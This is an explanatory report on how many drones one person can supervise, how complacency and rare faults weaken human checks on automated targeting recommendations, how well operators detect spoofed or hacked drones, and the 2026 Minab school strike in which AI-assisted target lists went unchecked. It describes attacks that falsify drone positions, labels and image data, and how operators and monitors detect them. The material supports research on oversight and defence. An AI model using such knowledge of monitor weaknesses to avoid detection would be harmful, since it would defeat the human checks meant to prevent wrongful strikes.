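Most military drones have needed at least one operator each. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating complex operations, describes this as the US military norm in 2019 and adds that US civil rules still limit a pilot to one small drone at a time without a waiver. Armed forces would like one person to run several machines, partly to save on staff and training. Much of the research is therefore about how many machines one person can keep working, rather than how many one person can check for faults.

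### The standard estimate

Suppose a drone can fly by itself for 60 seconds before it needs attention, and the operator then takes 20 seconds to deal with it. The 60 seconds is the drone's neglect time, meaning how long someone can ignore it before its performance falls below an acceptable level. The 20 seconds is its interaction time, meaning how long the operator takes to restore that performance. While the first drone flies by itself, the operator can spend 20 seconds on each of three others and return just as the first needs help again. The operator can therefore run four:

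number of machines = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 60 / 20 + 1 = 4

Researchers call the number of machines one person can supervise the fan-out. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on a mixed-reality display for drone fleets, still describes fan-out as the way to estimate how many drones one person can control. But this estimate assumes that the drones are alike, that they need help in regular turns and that the operator notices each problem at once.

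Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, dropped the last two assumptions. A drone may have to wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. They added both waits to the interaction time:

number of machines = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If a drone waits 10 seconds in the queue and another 30 seconds because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs attention (invented figures), the number of drones one person can supervise falls from four to 60 / (20 + 40) + 1 = 2. Cummings and Mitchell intended the result as an upper limit, not a prediction.

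In an experiment to measure the waits, 12 people, most of them officers or officer trainees, each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defenses. On average, dealing with a problem took 81.5 seconds and a drone waited 35 seconds in the queue. Problems that supervisors missed went unnoticed for an average of 263.7 seconds. Participants forgot to fire and left drones circling, or let them fly into danger. The simulation compressed hours into 30 minutes, so the relative lengths of these times matter more than the exact seconds. Including these waits reduced the estimated number of drones one person could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped.

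The 36% fall occurred under management by exception, where the software armed and fired automatically unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Automatic firing saved participants work but didn't make them notice everything else. In another version, the software tried to reduce their workload by highlighting upcoming busy periods and suggesting schedule changes. Participants became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones.

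Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are unreliable. The researchers also counted a problem as unnoticed whenever the participant was taking no action, though the participant may have been thinking for some of that time. Still, the length of these waits suggests that a supervisor can miss a problem even with time to spare.

### Why a busy machine may still be a faulty one

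Neglect time depends on how long a machine performs acceptably, and therefore on how "acceptably" is defined. A drone that flies its route, keeps its camera steady and sends in target reports on time meets most such definitions, even if every report has the wrong label. Better flight software lengthens the neglect time and raises the fan-out without making the labels more accurate.

If the neglect time rises to 600 seconds while the interaction time stays at 20, the formula gives 31 drones. If the operator also spends 20 seconds checking each drone's targets, a full round takes 620 seconds. A fault that starts at a random moment then waits about five minutes, on average, for its first check. If each check catches only half of the faults, the average wait before a fault is caught is 15 and a half minutes. In general, the average wait is *T*(1/*h* − 1/2), where *T* is the length of a round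 and *h* is the hit rate. Supervising 31 drones this way may be reasonable for aerial photography, but it is a poor choice for drones that can fire within a minute.

For a decision-support system, the number of recommendations an hour matters more than the number of machines. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. If that limit also applies to checking targets, a supervisor who needs 90 seconds for each recommendation should handle at most 28 an hour, rather than the 40 that would fill the hour.

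### Two video feeds, then three

Porat and colleagues, whose five drone operators monitored the technical health of about 15 aircraft, also tested how many drones one operator could use for surveillance. Ten experienced operators of drones or other military cameras took part. They first followed a vehicle through a city, using either one drone or a linked pair in which the second followed the first. They kept the camera locked on the vehicle 42% of the time with the pair and 31% with one drone. Many set one camera to a wide view and the other to a close one without being told to, so they didn't have to choose between breadth and detail as they would with a single camera.

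The next task used three drones for three jobs: guarding a building with several entrances, following any suspicious vehicle that left it, and scanning a shoreline. Each scenario lasted only four minutes and had eight events, no two at the same time. Seven of the ten operators gave up before the end, and the other three had only partial success.

The same line of research produced limits of about 15 aircraft and fewer than three. Someone monitoring aircraft health can compare a reading with its normal range at a glance, but someone watching a street has to remember which car is which and judge what people are doing. Checking a target recommendation is usually more like watching the street.

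Porat and colleagues then compared operators working alone with teams that had one person per drone. Everyone watched a building, reported vehicles entering and leaving, and followed suspicious ones. Some of the operators working alone had extra tools, such as a command that automatically moved the camera through a list of points.

| | Two drones: team of two | Two drones: one operator | Two drones: one operator with tools | Three drones: team of three | Three drones: one operator with tools |
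| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed vehicles leaving | 2% | 2% | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Missed vehicles entering | 3% | 4% | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Missed suspicious vehicles | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Same vehicle reported more than once | 15% | 5% | 5% | 25% | 8% |
| Time for the operation to settle down | 10 minutes | 6 minutes | 2 minutes | 13 minutes | 3.5 minutes |

With two drones, adding a second person barely reduced the misses. With three, the two-person team missed significantly less than the single operator, even though only the single operator had the tools. With four, single operators felt lost and some ignored one of the feeds, while the teams talked constantly and reported the same things repeatedly.

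Teams have a drawback in targeting. If two people report the same truck, a commander may think there are two trucks, or may take the second report as independent confirmation of the first. Porat and colleagues concluded that one operator does better than a team when the video feeds overlap, but worse when they are unrelated. This may partly explain why a single operator could manage three drones around one building when most operators had given up on three separate jobs, though the tools probably helped too.

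The mix of jobs one person does can matter more than the number of screens they watch. In a test with slow ground robots patrolling a fence, two people shared one robot, with one driving and the other watching, and missed 2% of the hazards on the fence. One person doing both jobs missed 5%, while one person who did no driving but watched the cameras of five robots missed 3%. Only three people did the last two tasks, so these figures are rough, but they suggest separating target checking from flying.

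Porat and colleagues also reviewed other researchers' studies, which found that operators could control four or five vehicles under management by consent, and 8 to 12 only under management by exception. Treating the larger number as greater capacity to supervise would be misleading, because the operator may never have looked at the actions that went ahead.

### One commander and a hundred robots

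Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* Their evidence comes from a US military research exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021, where a commander wearing a virtual-reality headset directed a mix of small drones and ground robots through a mock town. On one day the swarm had 91 real robots, later joined by 30 simulated ones.

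The commander gave each order, such as to survey a building, to a group of robots rather than to individual robots. The software then chose the robots, planned their routes and sent them home when their batteries ran low. Adding robots to a group therefore doesn't add much work as long as the group does what the commander expects.

Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, along with the noise in the room. Every five seconds, a program combined these into an estimate of workload from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. Of the 12,181 estimates, 377 (3.1%) were overloads. (The paper's figure of 3.2% seems to come from dividing by the number of estimates that were not overloads.) No estimate was low enough to count as underload.

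The longest overload lasted three minutes and 35 seconds, while the commander was trying to work out how many robots were still active, how many the mock enemy had disabled and how many needed new batteries. The highest workload estimate came while the commander was working out which robots were stuck and why others were returning. Finding out what has gone wrong in a swarm therefore seems to be harder than directing it, although a large group of visitors was also putting pressure on the commander at the time of the highest estimate.

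The exercise provides limited evidence about supervising targets. Printed codes stood in for fighters, bystanders and bombs, and the robots looked each code up in a table, so they had little chance to mistake a bystander for a fighter. The researchers measured workload but not how many faults the commander noticed. There were only two commanders, and both had worked on the project for four years. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers used a model to estimate the visual part of the workload, which one commander ranked as the heaviest.

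"One person" also leaves out the other staff who watched for safety, changed batteries and looked after the software that relayed orders. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how a second team in the same research program divided the work into five roles, including a "swarm health engineer". This division is probably a better model for targeting, because the person directing the attack doesn't have to stop to look for faults.

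The number of machines alone is a poor guide to workload, because four vehicles that each need conversation and judgment can be more work than a hundred that follow group orders. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) cites a simulated reconnaissance mission in which an operator with just four vehicles was above the acceptable workload most of the time, especially when communication was needed.

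Sudden changes in the number of machines also affect accuracy and workload. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 34 online volunteers watched seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones in four colors. One drone vanished during each clip, and the volunteer had to name its color. Volunteers were less accurate when the swarm had grown by eight or more drones since the previous clip than when its size had stayed the same. After small reductions, they still tended to report a higher workload, as if the effort of the larger swarm had carried over. The groups were small and the task was artificial, but a targeting system can produce the same kind of surge when it delivers a new batch of recommendations.

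### Other tasks make complacency worse

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people used a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic monitor checked for system malfunctions. The monitor sometimes missed a malfunction, which the participants were supposed to catch.

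In one experiment, an automated monitor caught a constant share of malfunctions for some participants, either high or low. For others, its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant monitor were catching substantially fewer of its failures than those with the changing one. In a second experiment, where watching the system was the only task, participants caught failures very efficiently whether or not the monitor's reliability changed.

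This work compared automated monitors whose reliability stayed constant, including consistently mediocre ones, with monitors whose reliability changed. It therefore doesn't prove that highly reliable automation makes its users careless, although people often cite it as proof. The changing monitors may have kept people alert because they could never settle on how much checking was needed. The second lesson, that people stop checking when they have other work to do, is more useful here, because deliberately making a targeting system erratic would be absurd.

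Later research broadly agrees about the effect of other tasks. Rebensky and colleagues cite a study in which operators neglected to monitor automated vehicles when they were busiest with other tasks. In an earlier air-traffic simulation where monitoring was the only task, people with a computer aid were no worse at catching the conflicts it missed than people without one. This fits the result for monitoring alone and counts against the idea that automation always dulls attention.

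Fatigue may also affect how much operators trust a decision-support system. Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tested 22 US Army drone operators in the evening, mostly after a duty day of more than 12 hours. The system alerted them to armored vehicles, and they had to check whether each vehicle was really there. Half the operators had a system with 10% false alerts, and the other half had one with 30%. Trust did not differ between the groups on two standard questionnaires. But among the most tired operators, those with the more accurate system trusted it much more than those with the less accurate one.

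Tired people might therefore base their trust more on a system's record instead of trusting it blindly. Wilson and colleagues cite two other studies with similar results, one of them a simulation with several drones. But splitting 22 people by both accuracy and fatigue leaves only a handful in each group, and the results concern trust rather than how many false alerts the operators caught. If the finding holds, it is only partly reassuring, because a tired supervisor with an excellent system would trust it most and have the least energy to look for its rare mistakes.

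### Too little to do

Giving supervisors too few machines can also hurt their performance. In *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, Planke, Lim and colleagues (2020) describe the usual model of workload as an upside-down U, with the best performance at moderate workload. People with too much work run out of time and divide their attention, while those with too little become less alert. Even in Porat and colleagues' two-drone task, the teams of two found the mission calm to the point of boredom.

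People detect less as a long watch goes on, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Early research on it concerned radar operators in the Second World War, but it also affects people who monitor automation. In a simulated 40-minute drive, participants monitored a partly automated car for hazards that might mean the automation was failing. They detected fewer hazards as the drive went on, and fewer still when the monitoring was more demanding. They also reported high workload and stress, which suggests that watching for rare events can be tiring.

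This seems to conflict with the flight simulator result, where people did very well when monitoring was their only task. The automatic aid probably failed often enough to keep them interested. Wilson and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment by Bagheri and Jamieson with the same three tasks, in which the better version of the aid caught 87.5% of system failures, leaving one in eight for the participant to find. A supervisor of a good targeting system might wait days for a single fault, so removing other duties would help at first but probably wouldn't keep them alert for a whole shift.

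### When the system is almost always right

Even a supervisor who stays awake and looks at everything can easily miss rare faults. People searching cluttered pictures, such as X-rays of luggage, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, partly because they learn to expect nothing and demand stronger evidence before they report something.

A simple model shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a supervisor gives each recommendation a suspicion score and rejects those that score above a threshold. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and they average 0 for sound recommendations and 2 for faulty ones. If the base rate of faulty recommendations is *b*, the threshold that produces the fewest mistakes is 1 + ½ ln((1 − *b*)/*b*).

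| Share of recommendations that are faulty | Threshold with the fewest mistakes | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% |

The supervisor is equally good at telling faulty recommendations from sound ones in both rows. The hit rate falls from 84% to 10% only because faults are rarer and the supervisor is trying to make as few mistakes as possible. Real people may not shift their threshold this far. But a hit rate measured in a trial where half the recommendations are wrong, as in several of the experiments on wrong advice, is likely to be lower in the field.

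If a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 10 are faulty, a planner who relied on the trial would expect the supervisor to miss one or two of the faults. At the lower hit rate, the supervisor would miss nine. That is still far better than using a bad system, since a supervisor facing 500 faults would miss about 80 even at the higher hit rate. But it would be a mistake to count the supervisor of a very reliable system as a second, equally strong safeguard.

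In this model, the supervisor could keep the threshold at 1 by treating a missed fault, which leads to a wrongful attack, as 99 times as bad as a wrong rejection. The supervisor would then catch eight of the ten faults but also reject about 157 of the 990 sound recommendations. Commanders might accept this for fixed targets if they had enough staff to recheck the rejected recommendations, but not in missile defense.

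Faults may also come in clusters, for example after a bad software update or when someone loads an outdated target list. A supervisor who has adjusted to months of nearly perfect recommendations will apply the same high threshold to the first wrong ones. If the supervisor has a 10% chance of catching each wrong recommendation and each check is independent, they are more likely than not to approve all of the first six.

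## Can a supervisor tell that a system has been hacked?

People can often recognize a hacked system if something prompts them to check it and they have a source of information the attacker has not altered. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with falsified navigation data, where a drone or aircraft was not where its instruments indicated. There is much less evidence about attacks that come without a warning, and hardly any about attacks on the software that labels targets.

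### Why a compromise is harder to see than a malfunction

*Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?* (Gontar, Homans and colleagues, 2018) compares a cyber-attack with a leak in an airliner's hydraulic system. When the system leaks, the crew gets an alert about low pressure, perhaps another about low fluid, and a checklist to follow. In an attack, the crew no longer knows which readings to trust, whether the usual procedure will work or what will go wrong next.

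The display may also draw on the falsified data. Suppose an attacker makes a drone report a false position. The map shows the drone there, and the software uses the same position to calculate the distance to the target and the time of arrival. All three agree because they rely on the same false reading, so the supervisor can't detect the falsification by comparing them.

To tell that a system has been hacked, the supervisor needs a source of information that the attacker has not altered. The drone's camera may be one, because it shows a river whether or not the satellite navigation is working, but it cannot serve as a check if the attacker has altered the picture too. A second map that uses the same position data would repeat any error in that data.

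### Comparing the camera with the map

In an experiment published in 2018, 36 people aged 19 to 34 each supervised several simulated drones. They sent the drones to targets, steered them around hazards and counted road intersections in the camera view. They also had to decide whether an attacker had falsified a drone's satellite navigation.

In a real attack, the drone turned at least 30 degrees off course, and its position on the map no longer matched what its camera showed. A warning appeared 10 to 20 seconds later. Other warnings were false. After any warning, the participant could compare the camera view with the map, then either override the drone and send it home or dismiss the warning.

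Each participant completed a tutorial and a practice session but had no special training in spotting attacks. They then completed two 18-minute sessions, one with three drones and six warnings and one with six drones and nine warnings. Eight of the 15 warnings were real. Participants recognized 78% of the real attacks and 84% of the false warnings. They judged every warning correctly in 23 of the 72 sessions and more than 80% of the warnings correctly in another 24.

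Twelve of the 36 participants lost at least one drone because they misjudged an attack. The researchers report this as 17% of participants, but it is a third. The 17% probably refers to 12 of the 72 sessions. The count of 12 people seems right, because the researchers also divide them into seven with no video-game experience and five with some.

Participants judged the warnings about equally well whether they supervised three drones or six, although with six, their drones took more than three times as much damage from hazards. But the warnings told participants which drone to examine, and busy supervisors are most likely to neglect working that out for themselves, so the result does not mean that one person can protect six drones as well as three.

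Participants who took longer to reach a verdict were less accurate (a correlation of −0.375). The researchers suggest encouraging earlier decisions, but difficult cases probably take longer and produce more mistakes, so hurrying people might not help. Participants who spent longer counting intersections were also slightly worse at recognizing attacks, which suggests that competing work had some effect after all.

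After a warning, participants could steer the drone toward a place where the camera and map would be easy to compare. They most often used distinctive road patterns, and 86% of their judgments from these about whether the drone had been hacked were right, compared with about 80% for coastlines and 81% for buildings. Steering toward a landmark is a good test because the supervisor knows in advance what the camera should show, but it would be much less useful over open sea.

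The main limitation is that people were warned of every attack. The researchers deliberately did not test whether people would notice an attack without a warning. The 78% is therefore the share of attacks that people confirmed once they knew where to look, and they might have found far fewer on their own.

### How much a verdict of "hacked" is worth

More than half of the warnings in the experiment were real. As with wrong recommendations, equally skilled supervisors reach less reliable verdicts when real attacks are rarer. The table applies the experiment's rates to 1,500 warnings, first with the experiment's mix of real and false warnings and then with an invented mix.

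| | 8 in 15 warnings real | 1 in 100 warnings real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real attacks | 800 | 15 |
| Real attacks judged "hacked" | 624 | About 12 |
| False warnings judged "hacked" | 112 | About 238 |
| Share of "hacked" verdicts that are right | 85% | 5% |

A supervisor with these rates is about 4.9 times as likely (0.78 / 0.16) to say "hacked" when the attack is real as when the warning is false. Each "hacked" verdict therefore multiplies the odds of an attack by about 4.9. If the initial probability of an attack is 1%, one verdict raises it to 5%, a second to 19% and a third to 54%, provided that each rests on separate evidence.

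Even a 5% chance that a system has been hacked may be a good reason to delay an attack on a building, though probably not to switch off a missile defense.

The hit rate may fall when attacks are rare. Under the previous section's model of rare faults, a supervisor who was as skilled as these participants and tried to make as few mistakes as possible would catch only about 4% of real attacks. About 64% of their "hacked" verdicts would be right, but they would hardly ever give one.

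Real supervisors may not become this cautious, but looking for attacks does resemble other long monitoring tasks. In *Cyber Vigilance*, Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues had people search internet traffic for signs of attack. They describe cyber defense as long, repetitive work with few critical signals, but warn against simply applying results from air traffic control, because cyber-defense displays contain far more information.

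### What pilots did without a warning

In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) tested 30 student pilots without an alarm. Each flew three short flights in a simulated Cessna, during which readings such as distance, heading or speed became false. Instruments that did not depend on satellite navigation stayed correct, and a map showed the aircraft's true track.

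The pilots took 46.7 seconds on average to respond. Beginners averaged 52 seconds and the most experienced group 42, but the published significance test is weak evidence of a difference because it appears to use six values rather than data from all 30 pilots. The pilots had earlier answered a questionnaire about their trust in satellite navigation and its risks, which may have made them more alert than usual.

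All the pilots seemed to assume at first that an instrument had failed. Some then followed the wrong procedure and ignored correct readings from the backup instruments. They had noticed a problem but misunderstood it, so the 46.7 seconds should not be taken as the time needed to recognize an attack.

A supervisor can sometimes respond correctly without knowing that a system has been hacked. Someone who thinks the targeting software has crashed can hold fire just as well as someone who suspects a hacker. The cause matters more for what they do next. Switching to the backup display is sensible after a malfunction, but after a hack the backup may also show false information, and other units may have the same problem.

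Gontar and colleagues tested pilots who had at least passed the theory exam for an airline licence. In a simulated approach to Munich, some pilots received a false sign that they had passed a radio beacon, which tempted them to turn too early. Each pilot flew the approach once with a warning from air traffic control that the aircraft might be under cyberattack and once without.

| | Correct turns with a warning | Correct turns without a warning |
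| --- | --- | --- |
| Navigation falsified | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Navigation sound | 8 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

The warning may have helped three pilots who were under attack and misled three who were not. Neither difference was statistically significant, but if the pattern is real, frequent false warnings would cause more wrong turns than true warnings would prevent. Inexperience does not explain the errors made under attack, because those pilots averaged about 6,000 flight hours, compared with 950 in the other group.

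Gontar and colleagues concluded that the pilots had not considered a cyberattack as an explanation for the problem. More than half of the pilots who were attacked without a warning apparently thought they had flown past the beacon, and turned at once. This was a reasonable response, since the needle moved just as it does when an aircraft passes a beacon.

### Does suspicion help?

A supervisor can use an automatic monitor to look for attacks. Researchers at the University of Virginia developed one called Sentinel, which runs separately from the system it protects. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, Sentinel looks for illogical behavior, such as a change of route that the pilot never ordered. The university reports that in flight tests it rapidly detected simulated attacks, including altered routes and altered data attached to images. The image data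 are especially relevant to targeting because a genuine photograph with the wrong location could lead to an attack on the wrong building.

In *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios*, Gay, Horowitz and colleagues (2019) tested how people work with such a monitor, called Sentinel. Thirty-two Air Force officers supervised an unmanned ground vehicle in eight scenarios. Sentinel gave a false alert in some scenarios and gave no alert during an attack in others. The second kind makes this one of the few tests of unannounced attacks on a remote vehicle.

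When the alert was false, 95.3% of the officers' responses were highly desirable. When the monitor missed an attack, the officers became more suspicious, looked for more information and took longer to respond. But 17.2% of their responses were less desirable, and the researchers classed 21.9% as over-reliance on the system. These two groups may overlap, so between 22% and 39% of the responses were poor.

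The officers therefore noticed something in many of the unannounced attacks, which is encouraging. But they were working with a device designed to detect attacks, so they almost certainly knew that one was possible. A supervisor on an ordinary shift may not be considering that possibility, and Gay and colleagues point out that military operators normally learn to trust their systems.

An alert alone did not make the officers more suspicious, but an alert combined with a real attack did. Gay's 2017 dissertation, *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems*, suggests that an alert prompts people to search more widely, and that what they find may then make them suspicious. Supervisors ought to use warnings this way, though it works only if there is real evidence to find.

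Across the scenarios, Gay and colleagues found that higher suspicion went with worse performance, which they measured by the quality and speed of the response. The attacks that the monitor missed probably raised more suspicion and were harder to handle, so the result doesn't prove that suspicion caused the poor responses. The effect on speed is also unclear, because the dissertation reports that more suspicious operators responded faster.

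### Choosing how to recover

Supervisors who suspect an attack have to decide how to respond. In *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems*, Kim, Horowitz and colleagues (2018) designed a simulation of this choice for military pilots. The pilot uses one or two small drones to search a battlefield for casualties. An attacker may change a drone's route and also falsify the ground display so that the drone appears to be on course. A warning from Sentinel, which runs on a separate computer, may be the pilot's only sign of trouble.

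The design has 12 scenarios, three for each combination of attack or no attack and alert or no alert. The pilot can repair the affected part, steer manually, land the drone, call in another one, abandon the mission or ignore the alert. For some options, Sentinel estimates how much of the system will work afterward and how many minutes the repair will take, with a margin of error. The pilot can also test a repair before relying on it, but this may delay help for the casualties.

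*Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2020), a summary by the Systems Engineering Research Center, says the researchers ran the simulation with pilots recruited at the Air Force's graduate school. They expected pilots with Sentinel to choose better solutions than either pilots or the automatic system alone. The summary presents this as a hypothesis and gives no figures, so it isn't evidence that the combination works better.

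The design is still useful because it treats stopping as one option among several. A supervisor of a targeting system could similarly reject one recommendation, check all recent ones by hand, or take the system out of use. Rejecting one would be enough for an isolated error, but a hack could affect every recommendation made since the attacker got in.

### One bad drone in a swarm

Supervisors of many drones may have to notice that a few have stopped behaving like the rest. Capiola, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Swarm Degradation*, repeated an experiment on this. In the original, online participants watched 21 simulated swarms for 30 seconds each. The share of drones that broke away from the group's movement varied between swarms. In both experiments, people were poor at telling when a swarm was degraded and how badly.

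Software did better in one respect. Capiola and colleagues used a program to measure how the drones clustered, and the clustering was related to the swarm's actual reliability. A display could show this clustering to the supervisor, but the display would be wrong if attackers falsified the drones' reported positions.

People also find it easier to see that a group of drones is behaving oddly than to find the drone responsible. In one scenario in *Trust Aware Emergency Response for A Resilient Human-Swarm Cooperative System* (2020), 51% of participants picked out the part of the swarm containing a failed drone, but only 11% directly identified the drone. In another scenario, 41% found the failed drone by noticing that its neighbors were moving abnormally, and 17% found it from its own movement.

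Errors can become easier to see as they build up. In *Trust Repairing for Human-Swarm Cooperation in Dynamic Task Response* (2020), participants judged whether a swarm was faulty with 55% accuracy in the first scenario, 96% in the second and 89% in the third. However, an armed swarm may already have attacked something by the time a fault is that obvious.

The participants in these experiments watched for drones that moved strangely. They would see no sign of a hack if a drone kept formation while its software mislabeled targets.

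### From a false position to a false target

A supervisor can check a drone's position against where it should be, for example by looking for the expected bend in the river on the camera. The label "launcher" is harder to check because the supervisor usually has no independent record of what the object is. How well the navigation findings apply to target selection therefore depends on what the attacker has altered.

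| What is false | What could expose it | Evidence that people can use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The drone's position | Landmarks in the camera view | Good, after a warning |
| The target's label, with a genuine image | The object in the image | Indirect, from experiments with wrong labels and advice |
| The image itself | Another sensor or a person at the scene | None in these experiments |
| The location attached to a genuine image | Landmarks in the image | Indirect, from the comparison of camera and map |

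The findings apply best to a false location, because the supervisor can again compare a picture with a map. They apply fairly well to a false label on a clear, genuine image. In the aircraft experiment, people who could see the object rejected much of the wrong advice, and nothing suggests they would do worse if a hacker had caused the error. But even a genuine image may be too unclear to show whether the label is right.

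Watching for longer also helps a supervisor less in detecting a false label than in detecting a diverted drone, because the drone moves farther from its route every minute while a lorry mislabeled as a launcher looks the same after an hour. In *Human Perceptions of Reliability of Autonomous Drone Systems Under Dynamic Disturbances*, the size of the disturbance affected whether participants ordered an autonomous drone to make an emergency landing, but changing a label does not disturb the drone's flight.

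An attacker can choose which errors a system makes, whereas errors from a malfunction occur regardless of their military value. Experiments with random errors may therefore overstate how often supervisors would notice errors caused by an attacker, even if the results are accurate for ordinary faults.

None of these experiments tested a corrupted target classifier, and there seems to be no published experiment in which supervisors had to notice one unprompted. The closest is probably the Australian experiment with trainee gunners, but the trainees knew the labels could be wrong, and the video under the labels was always genuine.

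## What happened when AI-assisted target lists were reviewed at wartime speed?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, a US strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US forces were using Maven, a decision-support system, to help find and rank targets in the war. The school was on a target list because an old record described the building as part of a naval base, and nobody who reviewed the list corrected the error.

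### From an old record to a missile

The school building had once belonged to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound, while images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. An image from December 2025 shows dozens of children playing in the yard. These details come from a July 2026 CNN investigation, summarized in Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026).

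An intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on reporting by the Los Angeles Times. A US official told AP that the analyst had identified the building as a school, but that the people developing targets never learned of it. The US military had therefore identified the building as a school at least six years before the strike.

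The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates. The Defense Intelligence Agency is years behind schedule in replacing it with a more automated system, MARS. The Decoder reports that staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry, using imagery that was seven years old. If that age is right, the imagery dated from about 2019 and should already have shown the fence and the new entrance. But a reviewer would have had to compare it with an older picture to notice the changes, and a fence alone doesn't show that a building is a school.

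In the weeks before the war, analysts had thousands of records to update and could not finish. They started with moving targets and sites that posed an immediate threat to US forces, and left most fixed sites for later. This order makes sense if the main worry is that a target has moved, because a truck's position can be out of date within the hour. But a building's use can change even though its location doesn't. The school's coordinates were presumably accurate, and only its description was wrong.

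The targets were marked in both MIDB and MARS as needing updated information before use, and adding a target to a strike list required a senior officer's approval. CNN's sources said that senior commanders approved the targets anyway. In *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reports that two of the sources said commanders did so for "expediency" and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. The sources are anonymous, and Central Command, which ran the campaign, declined to comment on their account.

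If the account is right, this failure differed from those in most of the experiments. Participants in those experiments had to notice that something was wrong, whereas the commanders had a warning and went ahead. They might have come to discount it if most of the records that carried it were still accurate. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 old records carry the same warning, and five of them describe buildings that have since changed use. A commander who ignores the warning is right 995 times out of 1,000, and the warning doesn't show which five records are out of date.

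That doesn't make ignoring it reasonable. If an analyst needs 15 minutes to compare each record with a recent image and a public map, checking all 1,000 takes 250 hours, or ten hours each for 25 analysts. A military that chooses when to start a war could probably find that time. Finding it during a missile attack would be harder, but a fixed building on a base doesn't require as fast a response as an incoming missile.

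People had one more chance to catch the error shortly before the strike. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that reviewers usually check targets again 24 to 48 hours ahead. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for a computer-vision program to compare satellite images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this at Minab. The arrangement has a weakness, since the program best able to spot a small change in an image runs only after a person has become suspicious.

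US doctrine also includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but whether the review included vetting isn't public.

The strike came during morning classes, between about 10:00 and 10:45. According to Just Security, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the compound three times. After the first impact, the principal reportedly moved students into an interior prayer room, which the second missile then hit. AP could not establish how many missiles struck the school itself.

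### Would a larger civilian-harm staff have caught it?

Before the war, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the staff who specialize in preventing civilian casualties. At Central Command, their number fell from ten to one full-time employee, according to Harici. Hegseth also shrank the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, a Pentagon office created in 2022 at the direction of Congress. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, told AP that this stopped the office's work on updating no-strike lists, which include schools and hospitals.

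The cuts did not create the error, and one former Pentagon official went too far in calling the bombing a natural result of these changes. The analyst wrote the note in 2019, before the office existed, and the office did not connect the note to the target database in the years when it was fully staffed. Bryant himself said people at the Pentagon knew the no-strike list was out of date while he worked there.

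They may well have removed a chance to correct it. A specialist whose only job is to look for schools and clinics near planned targets asks a different question from an analyst told to supply targets quickly. The no-strike list could also have served as a separate check on MIDB, but only if someone had entered the school in it. One person could hardly do that work for thousands of targets in the days before a war.

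### Were people or AI to blame?

Many people blamed AI at first, partly because of news reports about the use of Claude, Anthropic's language model, in US military operations. In the first official explanations, US officials told The New York Times (2026) that the mistake was probably a common human error and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. They said that Claude does not directly create targets, although it works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

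Albergotti makes the fullest case for this view. The base at Minab was a deliberate target, which analysts had probably added to Central Command's list long before the war, but the military mainly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets. People missed the changes in the satellite images and missed or failed to record public information about the school, which even appeared in Iranian business listings. Albergotti argues that software able to read that much material could have prevented the disaster.

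A later account gives AI a larger role. Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Russian newspaper's summary of the US news agency's investigation, reports that the Pentagon's internal inquiry blamed outdated intelligence, satellite images that nobody had updated in time, and excessive trust in AI. Bloomberg reported that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated data.

Both accounts could be right, because Maven handles information that other people and systems have collected. Palantir built the program, which lets users plan a strike in minutes instead of hours or days, and Claude scans and summarizes documents for it. But if the information includes a ten-year-old description of a building that is now wrong, a faster program can give users that description sooner without correcting it.

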